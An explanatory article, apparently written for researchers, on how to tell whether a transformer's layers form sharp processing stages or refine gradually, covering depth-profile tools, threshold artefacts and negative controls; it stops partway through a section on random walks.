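# Evidence for a sharp boundary between processing stages in a transformer

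## Layers, depth profiles and the claim that a transformer works in stages

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The layers all have the same design and differ only in the weights learned in training. Many researchers nevertheless report that layers at different depths do different work, and that one kind of processing gives way to another at a particular layer, called a *boundary*. The evidence is usually a *depth profile*, a quantity measured after each layer and plotted against layer number. Interpreting a depth profile requires knowing how layers pass information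 to one another.

### How a layer changes the residual stream

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds something to it. If h_l stands for the vector at one token position after layer l, then

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

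where a_l is the attention output and m_l the MLP output. The starting vector h_0 is the token's embedding. At the top of the stack the model normalises the last vector, multiplies it by an output matrix (the *unembedding*) and converts the result into probabilities.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes to it by addition, so information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. Layer 20 can therefore read directly what layer 3 wrote.

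Addition also makes neighbouring layers look alike. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the vectors before and after each layer of Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers. The first and last layers turned the vector by nearly a right angle. In the layers between, the vectors for 99.6 per cent of tokens turned by a roughly even 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.90. Layers can be this similar without the updates being tiny. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) found in eight models that updates are roughly at right angles to the stream. A perpendicular update has to be about 48 per cent as long as the stream vector to turn it by 0.45 radians.

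Suppose that every middle layer added an update of that relative size, at right angles to everything already in the stream. The cosine similarity would be 0.90 between neighbours, 0.66 between layers four apart and 0.35 between layers ten apart. Layers 5 and 15 would look like the products of two different processes, even though every layer had made the same kind of update. Evidence of a boundary therefore has to come from how the change is distributed across the layers in between, not just from a large difference between two distant layers.

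### What the tools plot against depth

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. The depth profile is the probe's accuracy at each layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Alain and Bengio, introduced the linear version and reported that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, instead found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers when they probed language models for whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. High accuracy means that the property is readable at that layer, but the model may not use it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews further criticisms about baselines,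 metrics and the choice of classifier.

The *logit lens* applies the model's own last normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate vector h_l to get a next-token prediction for that layer. The *tuned lens*, described in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), first replaces h_l with A_l h_l + b_l, where the matrix A_l and the vector b_l are trained for each layer to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. With either lens one can plot the prediction's entropy (how undecided it is), its KL divergence from the final output (how far apart the two probability distributions are) or the rank of the token that the model eventually chooses. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens did, so a jump at layer 21 would have been caused by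 the choice of lens. A token that leads at layer 10 may also not be the model's final choice, since later layers can overwrite it, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares two layers. The researcher runs one set of inputs through the model, tabulates how similar each input is to every other at each of the two layers, and measures how well the two tables agree. CKA is 1 when the inputs have the same arrangement in both layers, apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 when the arrangements have little in common. The usual plot is a square heat map with layers on both axes. Any residual network should show a bright band along the diagonal, for the reason given above, so the sign of a boundary between stages is a block with an edge. Lad and colleagues report block-like structure in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B.

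*Effective rank* estimates how many directions a layer's vectors mainly occupy. It is calculated from the singular values σ_j of a matrix of token vectors, which measure the matrix's strength along each of its main directions. Each direction's share is p_j = σ_j² / Σσ², and the entropy of these shares is H = −Σ p_j log p_j. One common definition of effective rank is e^H. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) plots H against depth. Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. If one of the ten takes 99 per cent of the total and the other nine divide the rest equally, effective rank falls to 1.08. A single token can cause such a collapse through a *massive activation*, a value hundreds or thousands of times larger than its neighbours, usually on the first token. A steep drop in effective rank may therefore reflect that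 token alone.

The remaining two tools interfere with the model. *Ablation* means removing a component and measuring how the output changes. Researchers can delete layer l by setting h_l equal to h_(l−1), then plot the damage against l. Lad and colleagues found that their models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or neighbouring layers were swapped, though deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. A layer may do useful work even if deleting it causes little damage, because later layers sometimes compensate for the loss.

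*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) copied the activation from a prompt whose answer was "positive" or "negative" into the same layer of Pythia-6.9B as it processed a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The profile is the share of each type of answer, plotted against the patched layer.

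### Stages or gradual refinement

Several papers divide a transformer's layers into groups with different jobs. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, the first assembling words from tokens and the last sharpening the final prediction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three, called Mix-Compress-Refine, in which massive activations mark off the middle one. Lombardo and colleagues also derive three phases from the geometry of the directions that carry the prediction. Gupta and colleagues describe a "Guess-then-Refine" process in which early layers propose very common tokens and later layers replace them with tokens that suit the context. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, summarise work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on a middle phase in which the representations temporarily spread into more dimensions. Untrained models do not show this phase.

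Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write that layer behaviours "change sharply in depth", citing Lad and colleagues. But the cited paper calls its stage boundaries approximate and allows several stages to occur within one layer.

The rival picture, which comes from research on image networks, is *iterative refinement*, in which every layer slightly improves the same estimate. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) tried to explain why other researchers could remove single layers from trained residual networks, or shuffle some of them, with little loss of accuracy. If each layer built a new representation out of the previous one, this should have greatly reduced accuracy. They concluded that successive layers estimate the same features with decreasing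 error.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Write F_j for what block j adds to the vector h_j, and L for the loss, the error that training reduces. To first order, the loss at the top of the network is

L(h_top) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j · ∂L/∂h_j

with the sum running over the blocks from i upwards. Training lowers the left side, which pushes each product on the right below zero, so each block tends to take a small step downhill on the loss. The measured products were indeed negative, most clearly in the higher blocks. But the approximation needs small updates, and in some of their networks the lowest blocks changed the vector by up to twice its own length. Removing the first block there ruined accuracy. Even this founding study of refinement found a division of labour between the bottom of the network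 and the rest.

Several observations support the refinement view in language models. Belrose and colleagues found that tuned-lens predictions move smoothly towards the final output, with lower error at each successive layer. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes running a chosen range of layers more than once, without retraining, and reports modest but consistent gains in accuracy, which would be unexpected if those layers finished their job in one pass. Liu and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the middle layers of deeper models turn the vector by smaller angles, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so extra depth seems to divide the same work among more layers.

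The two pictures are compatible. Greff and colleagues placed refinement inside stages, and located the switch between stages at the points where an image network changes the size of its representation. A standard transformer's residual stream keeps the same width throughout, so a boundary in the middle would have to arise in training. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe a "phase transition" near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, after which the second half only refines the prediction. Liu and colleagues reject the idea that each layer handles its own level of abstraction, but they allow for functional groups, each made up of many similar layers that share a role different from those of other groups.

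Tolerance to deleting a layer cannot show whether a transformer works in stages or by pure refinement, because a stage of ten similar layers would survive the loss of one just as well as a refinement process would. How quickly one group of layers gives way to the next is still disputed. The change may be a *step*, complete within about one layer, or a *ramp* spread over many.

### Why the difference matters in practice

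Researchers who work on a model's internals have to choose layers. When probing a model that changes sharply between layers, a researcher who samples every fourth layer may miss the layers on the side of the boundary they need. If the change is gradual, neighbouring layers give similar answers, so the exact choice matters less. The best choice also depends on the task. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that intermediate layers work best for embedding tasks, which use the model's vectors to represent a text, while text generation benefits from the full depth.

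Model editing changes stored facts by altering weights. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits spread over a group of layers succeeded better than edits to one layer, which favours groups over single critical layers. Pruning removes layers to save computation, and relies on those layers being redundant. How redundant they are depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite a study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but a larger effect on mathematics.

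A monitor can also read every layer or only one. Belrose and colleagues used the whole sequence of tuned-lens predictions to detect prompt injection, often with near-perfect accuracy. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the model's input. A monitor that read one layer would need less compute, but it would have to keep working if moved to another layer. In Pythia 12B, a lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with modestly worse predictions. The predictions worsened more when a lens trained on layer 5 or later, where the vectors contain two outlier dimensions, was applied to earlier layers, which lack them.

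### Four kinds of evidence for a boundary

Researchers defend a proposed boundary with agreement between tools, changepoint statistics, interventions and replication. Agreement is persuasive when the tools could have failed independently. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues saw the relative size of the layers' updates, the direction of those updates and the logit-lens predictions all change at around the same depth, but all three are measured from the same residual stream and could share a distortion. In Pythia 12B, for example, two outlier dimensions dominate the similarity between layers, and when Belrose and colleagues removed them, a smooth drift with depth appeared. Two similarity measures that both included those dimensions could agree on a boundary produced entirely by them.

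A changepoint is the layer at which the parameters of a statistical model of the depth profile change. Researchers can estimate it with a stated procedure instead of judging it by eye, but the procedure still depends on assumptions. For example, Lombardo and colleagues assume that the profile rises, levels off and falls, and they look for one breakpoint in each half. This kind of search returns a layer whether the bend is gentle or sharp.

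Interventions test whether the model's behaviour depends on the proposed difference. Gupta and colleagues found that patching began to change the type of answer at the layers where the tuned lens had indicated a transition. Because the patching did not use the lens, this is better support than a second curve from a related lens would have been, at least for questions with a fixed set of answers.

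A finding can be replicated with new prompts, model sizes, model families or training runs, and each tests something different. Lombardo and colleagues compared eight models from two families, which makes it less likely that their result is specific to one design. Running ten thousand prompts through a single trained model makes it less likely that a result depends on the choice of text, but it doesn't show whether the boundary would appear at the same layer after a second training run with the same recipe.

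## Stating a boundary claim precisely enough to test

The statement "the model switches to prediction at layer 20" fits almost any depth profile because it doesn't specify which quantity switches, how many layers the switch takes, or whether it happens for every token. Calling the switch a "phase transition" adds little precision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses that term for any qualitative shift during training or with scale, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. Lad and colleagues apply it to three quantities near the middle of a model: the alignment of the residual stream with the vocabulary, the balance between attention and MLP computation, and the fall in KL divergence from the final output. These quantities may change at different layers, and some may change more abruptly than others.

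### The five parts of a claim

Boundary claims have no standard form, but a testable one must state at least five things: what quantity changes, where it changes, how many layers the change spans, how large it is, and which tokens, prompts, tasks and models the claim covers.

Whether a boundary looks sharp can depend entirely on which quantity is measured. Suppose that a 40-layer model is choosing between two tokens. The eventual winner's raw score, or *logit*, starts 4.9 below the other token's and gains exactly 0.25 on it at every layer, so no layer contributes more than any other. The winner takes the lead at layer 20, and a plot of the top-ranked token shows a clean switch there. The winner's probability, calculated from the same scores, changes much more slowly. Its *transition width*, the number of layers over which a quantity covers the middle 80 per cent of its total change, is about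 17 layers. The score difference has a transition width of 32 layers.

A claim about where a boundary lies needs a tolerance and a stated way of counting layers. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last of their three phases took up 21.2 per cent of the layers on average across eight models, with a spread of 8.6 percentage points, or nearly three layers in a 32-layer model. *Relative depth*, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, may also be the wrong scale, because in their deeper models the middle phase grew while the last one kept roughly the same number of layers. A final phase of seven layers starts at a relative depth of 0.78 in a 32-layer model and 0.89 in a 64-layer model, so placing the boundary at 78 per cent of depth is a different claim from placing it seven layers from the end.

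The layer that performs a computation may come before the layer where its result becomes visible. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) places a "Transition Point" at layer 18 of Llama3-8B, between a "Silent" phase and a "Decisive" one. Removing layer 17, at the end of the Silent phase, hurt performance much more than removing layer 19, and removing layers 17 and 18 together did the most damage. A researcher who reports a boundary at layer 18 should therefore state whether the computation happens there or its effect first appears there.

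A boundary claim should give separate figures for the width and the size of the change. If a profile falls evenly over 40 layers, except that a third of its total fall happens at layer 20, its transition width is about 28 layers even though it contains a real step. A profile can also change within one layer, but by too little to matter.

Researchers omit the scope of a boundary claim more often than any other part. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of text and acknowledge that this may hide effects specific to certain classes of token. A boundary found in one architecture may also be absent in another. Blayney and colleagues studied looped models, which run the same group of layers several times, and did not consistently find the compression that marks the middle stage in Mix-Compress-Refine.

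With invented numbers, the claim about layer 20 might become: "In this 40-layer model, for at least 80 per cent of tokens in a sample of web text, the KL divergence between the tuned-lens prediction and the final output falls by at least 3 bits between layers 18 and 22, with a transition width of at most two layers." The claim would be refuted if the transition were nine layers wide, the step came at layer 30, the divergence fell by only half a bit, or only a third of the tokens showed the step. The researcher should choose the numbers before seeing the profile, because it is easy to choose limits that fit a curve one has already plotted.

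### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a measured quantity changes abruptly, which describes only the shape of the curve. In the two-token example, the top-ranked token changes abruptly even though every layer makes the same contribution.

A stronger claim is that the layers' computation changes abruptly, which would require the layers just before and just after the boundary to do different things to the same input. Some of the best evidence comes from the weights. Lad and colleagues counted *prediction neurons*, units in the MLPs whose output weights raise the probability of particular tokens. These neurons appear around the midpoint and become more common until about 85 per cent of the way through the model. The mix of neurons therefore does change, but gradually, over roughly a third of the model's depth.

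The strongest claim is that the whole model passes from one stage to another. This requires one kind of work to stop and another to start within the same few layers for most tokens. Lombardo and colleagues' results do not establish this. Their breakpoints divide the geometry of the residual stream into three phases, but the share of cases in which the target token ranked first, or in the top five, changed continuously through all three.

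*Tabular foundation models*, which make predictions from tables of data, show a similar mixture. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that their internal vectors change gradually within blocks of layers and more drastically between blocks. It still argues that the stages can overlap, because their computations do and layers duplicate one another's work. An edge in a similarity plot therefore doesn't rule out two functions running side by side across it.

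### Rival explanations

At least four other effects can produce what looks like a sharp boundary, or hide a real one. They would lead to different results on single prompts, other measures and subsets of tokens.

| Explanation | Average profile | Profiles of single prompts | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp boundary shared by all prompts | Step | Steps at the same layer | Measures of different kinds agree on the layer |
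| Ramp | Ramp | Ramps | The width stays large within a single prompt |
| Steps at different layers | Ramp | Narrow steps, scattered over many layers | The location depends on the prompt |
| Artefact of the measure | Step | Steps | The step vanishes under another measure, or appears in an untrained model |
| One-layer event in a few tokens | Step, if those tokens dominate the measure | Flat for most tokens | The step vanishes when the researcher leaves those tokens out |

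Massive activations are the obvious candidate for the last row. The third row is easy to miss because averaging abrupt steps that occur at different layers produces a gradual ramp.

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) argue that a discrete switch happens at the *saturation layer*, the layer from which the logit lens's top-ranked token no longer changes. In one text, the tokens "wanted" and "the" both led the 48-layer GPT-2 XL to predict "artist", but saturation came at layer 25 for "wanted" and layer 40 for "the". Even if both switches are real, the two tokens do not share a boundary.

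It is less clear whether they are real switches, because a rank jumps even when the scores behind it change gradually. The researchers tested the idea by patching activations from one token's run into another's. Saturation often occurred at the layer that received the activation if the activation came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer. They compare the result to a step function. But an activation from the saturation layer already ranks the right token first, and the test again gives only a yes-or-no result based on rank, so a gradual change in the scores could produce much the same pattern.

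Lioubashevski and colleagues also found that the top-ranked token settles first, then the second, and so on. The same order appeared, down to the fourth token, in a copy of GPT-2 XL with random weights. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which rank was being settled, with 91 per cent accuracy in the trained model (chance was 20 per cent) and 86 per cent in the untrained one (chance was 33 per cent). They conclude that the order is inherent in the architecture. If so, it is not evidence that training divided the layers into stages.

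### The debate about stages in psychology

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to divide mental processing into stages, because they could time a person's response but not observe the steps that led to it. In the 1860s, Donders tried to work out the duration of a stage by comparing reaction times on different tasks. A century later, Saul Sternberg proposed the *additive-factor method* in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969).

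Suppose that a response requires stage A and then stage B, with no overlap. If an experimental factor F affects only A, and a factor G affects only B, then the reaction time is

RT(F, G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G)

where T_A and T_B are the durations of the two stages. Changing both factors should then slow the response by the sum of their separate effects. If a fainter stimulus adds 50 milliseconds and a less familiar response adds 80, the two together should add 130. A combined effect of 170 would mean that the factors interact, which suggests that they affect a stage in common.

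Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, stated the principle more generally: two processes are distinct if each can be altered without altering the other. When processes A and B each have their own measure, the researcher has to show that one factor, F, changes A's measure but not B's, and that another, G, changes B's measure but not A's. Without evidence that G changes B's measure, F's lack of effect on it might only mean that the measure is too insensitive to register anything.

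Sternberg's clearest example is an experiment by Seth Roberts, who trained rats to press a lever for food that became available a fixed time after a signal. On trials without food, the rats pressed faster until about when food was due, then slowed down. Increasing the waiting time from 20 to 40 seconds moved this peak by 20 seconds and changed its height by only 1.3 presses a minute. Raising the probability of food from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the height by 42 presses a minute and moved the peak by only 1.1 seconds. The unwanted effect was therefore about 3 per cent of the wanted one for the peak's height and 6 per cent for its timing. For brain-imaging data, Sternberg suggests treating a measure as unchanged only if the unwanted effect stays below a small share of the wanted one, for example 10 per cent.

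James McClelland showed in 1979 that additive effects on reaction time need not come from separate stages. In his *cascade model*, all the processes run continuously, and each passes on partial results as they become available. Factors that change the speed of different processes should still have additive effects, while those that change the speed of the same process tend to interact. Under the additive-factor method, this pattern would count as evidence of stages. Miller, van der Ham and Sanders (1995), in *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity*, extended the point to a wider range of models with overlapping processes. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, showed that factors affecting separate processes can interact when some processes run at the same time, so an interaction doesn't establish that two factors affect the same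 process.

Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, conceded that additivity supports stages but does not imply them. But he pointed out that every rival model shown to produce additivity also contains distinct processes that respond to different factors. Additive times are therefore good evidence for two processes, but weaker evidence that one ends before the other begins. To choose between the models, Roberts and Sternberg had examined the variance of reaction times as well as the mean. In five data sets, a stage model with independent durations passed this test and its competitors failed. Researchers can do the same with depth profiles by examining how the layer of change varies between prompts, as well as the average curve.

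### What carries over to layers

Psychologists had to infer the order of mental operations. The order of a transformer's layers is known, but it does not settle the order of their functions. Sternberg distinguishes a *process*, an operation that occupies a period of time, from a *processor*, the machinery that carries it out. A stage is a process and a layer is a processor, so one layer can contribute to two stages. In layer 20, for example, some attention heads could still be gathering context while the MLP is already promoting output tokens. Sternberg also notes that two processes taking turns (A, B, A, B) can be indistinguishable from A followed by B when only the total time is known. The cascade model is a serious alternative to discrete stages in transformers because the residual stream passes partial results upwards at every layer and no signal marks when an earlier function is complete.

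Reaction time has no direct counterpart in a standard transformer, which runs all its layers for every token, however hard the prediction. A researcher could instead measure how removing two layers, separately and together, affects the model's loss. The results would be hard to interpret, because the residual stream is a sum and so some additivity comes from the architecture. Later layers may also compensate for the removed ones, which would create interactions between otherwise unrelated layers.

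Separate modifiability carries over better, provided the researcher applies it to functions rather than layers. Layers meet it trivially, since anyone can edit the weights of layer 5 without touching those of layer 25. To test a boundary between assembling words and choosing an output, a researcher might misspell words in a multiple-choice question, which should disturb the first function, and replace the option letters with unfamiliar symbols, which should disturb the second. The measure of the second function has to reflect how the later layers operate, not just the quality of the vectors they receive. Otherwise, misspellings could lower the score even if those layers were working exactly as before.

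The researcher should also try other dividing lines. If the boundary is at layer 20, a dividing line at layer 12 leaves word-assembling layers on both sides, so misspellings should affect the measures on both sides. If the two functions overlap from layer 12 to layer 28, no single dividing line will separate them cleanly, even if each function can be altered without the other.

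## Measuring the depth profile and choosing controls

To place a boundary between layers 18 and 22, a researcher needs a depth profile fine enough to tell those layers apart. Sampling too few layers or smoothing the curve can destroy that precision before any statistical test is run. The choice of score can also add a jump to a profile that has none. Controls help catch these errors. A *negative control* is a case where no learned boundary can exist, and a *positive control* is a case where the researcher knows one exists.

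### Recording the profile

Suppose a researcher samples a 32-layer model at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 and finds that the whole change falls between layers 8 and 16. A step at layer 13 and a steady ramp across those eight layers would produce the same five numbers. Sampling every layer usually takes little extra time, because a single run of the model computes them all. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, extracted representations from every layer of three small models for 150 prompts in under four hours on one consumer graphics card. Training a probe or a tuned lens for each layer takes longer. A researcher with limited compute can scan coarsely first and then measure every layer around the candidate boundary, using new prompts for the second pass because the first set has already influenced where to look. Reading the residual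 stream between the attention and MLP parts of each layer doubles the number of points and shows which part made the change.

The researcher should store a separate curve for every prompt, since averaging across prompts can hide steps that occur at different layers. Averaging over tokens can also distort the depth profile. For multi-token prompts, Pandey and colleagues averaged the vectors at all positions. If the first token of a ten-token prompt has a massive activation that makes its vector 100 times as long as each of the others, it supplies more than 90 per cent of that average, and the profile mostly describes that one token. Repeating the analysis without the first token is a simple way to check for this.

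Smoothing should come after the test, if it is done at all. A five-layer moving average turns a step between two neighbouring layers into a ramp with a transition width of four layers. It also introduces correlated errors. If the errors at different layers are independent, the smoothed errors at neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.8, because their averages share four of five values. The resulting slow swings look like changes of level, and a test that assumes independent errors will overstate their significance.

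### How a threshold makes a ramp look like a step

Accuracy, like any pass-or-fail score, applies a threshold to something that may change smoothly. Take a 32-layer model that is choosing between a right and a wrong token. The *margin* is the right token's logit minus the wrong one's. Averaged over prompts, it rises in a straight line from −3 at the bottom of the model to 3 at the top, a gain of 0.1875 per layer. Each prompt lies above or below this line by a fixed amount, and these amounts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model is right about a prompt at a given layer if the margin there is positive, so

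accuracy at layer l = Φ(m_l / 0.5)

where m_l is the average margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is 10 per cent when m_l is −0.64 and 90 per cent when it is 0.64. The margin covers that distance in 1.28 / 0.1875 layers, or about 7. On a plot of accuracy, the model would be almost always wrong up to layer 12 and almost always right from layer 20, although every layer contributed the same amount.

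For a spread σ and a gain of g per layer, the accuracy transition is about 2.56 σ/g layers wide. Reducing the spread from 0.5 to 0.1 narrows the transition to 1.4 layers. Choosing very similar prompts can therefore make a boundary look sharper even though the model works the same way.

The table gives the transition width of several scores in this example. The figures for probability, log-probability and the Brier score (here the squared difference between 1 and the correct token's probability) are for a prompt with the average margin.

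| Score | Transition width in layers |
|---|---|
| Margin | 25.6 |
| Probability of the right token | 19.5 |
| Log-probability of the right token | 19.0 |
| Brier score | 16.4 |
| Accuracy, prompts spread by 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy, prompts spread by 0.1 | 1.4 |

Continuous scores distort the ramp too, but much less than accuracy does. A margin that jumped from −3 to 3 within one layer would produce a step in every row, so plotting several scores is an easy way to check for such a jump. Separate curves for each prompt don't help if the score is accuracy, since accuracy on a single prompt can only jump between 0 and 1.

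### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had the same argument about model size. *Emergent abilities* are skills that small models lack and larger ones have, and they often seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness comes mainly from how answers are scored. Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵, which rises from 3 to 59 per cent as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5.

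They tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by token errors instead of fully correct answers, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

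Small test sets cause a similar problem in depth profiles. With 50 questions, the lowest measured accuracy above zero is 2 per cent, so a layer with a true accuracy of 0.5 per cent will usually score zero.

Changing the metric does not remove every apparent jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues had used an emergence score that divides the total change by the size of a typical step. The survey points out that four models scoring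 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get only 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, despite the jump at the end. On a depth profile, the formula would mislead in the opposite direction, giving a straight line with 32 equal steps a score of 32.

The preprint *Layer-Wise Analysis Reveals Universal Discrete Emergence Across Large Language Model Architectures* reports layer-by-layer probing of seven models on mathematics, logic, common sense and language understanding. For nearly every combination of model and task, accuracy rose abruptly at a particular depth, then levelled off at a consistent value. The preprint presents this as strong evidence of discrete phase changes across depth and suggests that abilities are either absent or fully expressed.

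The margin example produces the same pattern without a phase change. Its accuracy also levels off, because once an answer passes, a larger margin doesn't change its pass-or-fail score. The preprint's finding that simpler language tasks emerge in shallower layers doesn't require phase changes either. If a harder task started from a margin of −4.5 and gained at the same rate, its accuracy would pass 50 per cent at layer 24 instead of layer 16. The claim of a phase change would be much stronger if continuous scores from the same probes also jumped within a stated number of layers.

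*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) reports almost the opposite pattern. Across a range of open models, every layer, from the lowest to the highest, contributes equally to improving next-token prediction. Both findings could be accurate, since equal contributions can look like an abrupt change when measured against a threshold, though the two works studied different tasks.

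### Rules that find a transition in any profile

Some procedures find a transition whatever the data. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for "reasoning hops" in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer mathematics model. They measured the average length of the activation vectors at each layer and counted a hop wherever the change from the previous layer was at or above the 75th percentile of all such changes. With 28 layers there are 27 changes, so seven always qualify unless there are ties. The model averaged 7.00 hops both when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step. Sahoo and colleagues cite the identical counts as a sign that the two modes are similar internally, but random numbers would also give seven hops.

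Their measure of reasoning depth has a related flaw. It combines the share of layers with above-median activations, the share of layers with hops, and a term for how much the activations vary across layers. In a 28-layer model the first share is always a half and the second always a quarter, so only the variation term can differ between problems. More than 90 per cent of responses scored within 0.01 of each other, which the paper attributes to uniform computational depth regardless of a problem's complexity.

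The positions of the hops depend on the data, although their number does not. All seven key layers lay between layers 20 and 28, where the activations grew quickly. But when Sahoo and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, accuracy fell most at layer 6, so the rule did not select the layers that mattered most for the answer.

Pandey and colleagues divided GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B into three phases, with boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth, then reported that the phase boundaries were consistent across the three models. These fractions put the boundaries at layers 3 and 9 of a 12-layer model and layers 7 and 21 of a 28-layer model, regardless of the activations. The data can still show that the regions differ. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60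 to 0.70 in the last quarter. A gradual rise and fall could also produce those ranges. The paper's numbers also need checking, because the caption of a figure on ambiguous words describes a result as coming from "mock data".

A rule for detecting boundaries must be able to return none, so a search that always returns two breakpoints is unsuitable. Before applying a rule to a model, the researcher can run it on straight lines with random noise added and count how often it detects a boundary. The researcher should set the threshold using those runs or one of the negative controls below, not a percentile of the profile being tested.

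### Untrained networks as negative controls

The simplest negative control is the same architecture with random weights, analysed with the same prompts and code. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) used it on TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. In the trained model, the number of dimensions that the representations occupy rises with depth and then falls. Randomising every weight removed this pattern, and so did randomising only the 24 main blocks while keeping the trained embedding and decoder. The second test is more informative because it shows that the trained embedding alone cannot produce the pattern.

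Some measures change with depth even in untrained networks. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that transformers with random weights strongly prefer particular next tokens. It attributes these preferences to a contraction that makes the representations of different input sequences more alike. A researcher who saw the representations of different prompts converge with depth in a trained model could easily mistake this effect for a learned stage.

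Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens settled in order less strictly in the untrained GPT-2 XL than in the trained one. They scored agreement with perfect order from −1 to 1, counting ties as disagreements. The average was 0.187 in the trained model and 0.082 in the untrained one, both well above what randomly shuffled layers would give (p < 0.001).

They attributed the order to the architecture, but still interpreted each saturation event as a discrete switch between tasks and argued that this challenges the iterative refinement view. The control weakens that argument because a network with random weights also saturated in order, though it had learned no tasks to switch between. Finding ordered saturation in a trained model therefore hardly favours either view. Training may explain why the order was stronger in the trained model, but a stronger order doesn't show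 that the transitions were more abrupt.

Ordinary statistics might account for the order. Among many random scores, the gaps between the highest ones tend to shrink further down the ranking. If the scores have an exponential tail, the expected gap between the k-th highest score and the next is proportional to 1/k. The top token therefore has the largest lead, so later layers are least likely to displace it.

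The study also shows that the choice of control can change the conclusion. Lioubashevski and colleagues trained their classifier on random vectors with the same mean and variance as the real activations, and it performed at about chance. That control alone would have suggested that training the transformer had produced the signal, but the classifier also worked on the untrained network. They ran their patching experiment only on trained models, so its step-like result might also appear with random weights.

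### Random walks and spurious breaks

An untrained network can also be too weak a control. In Pandey and colleagues' untrained models, the similarity between neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92, whereas in trained GPT-2 it fell as low as 0.35. The untrained layers made smaller changes, so there was less variation in which a pattern of any kind could appear.

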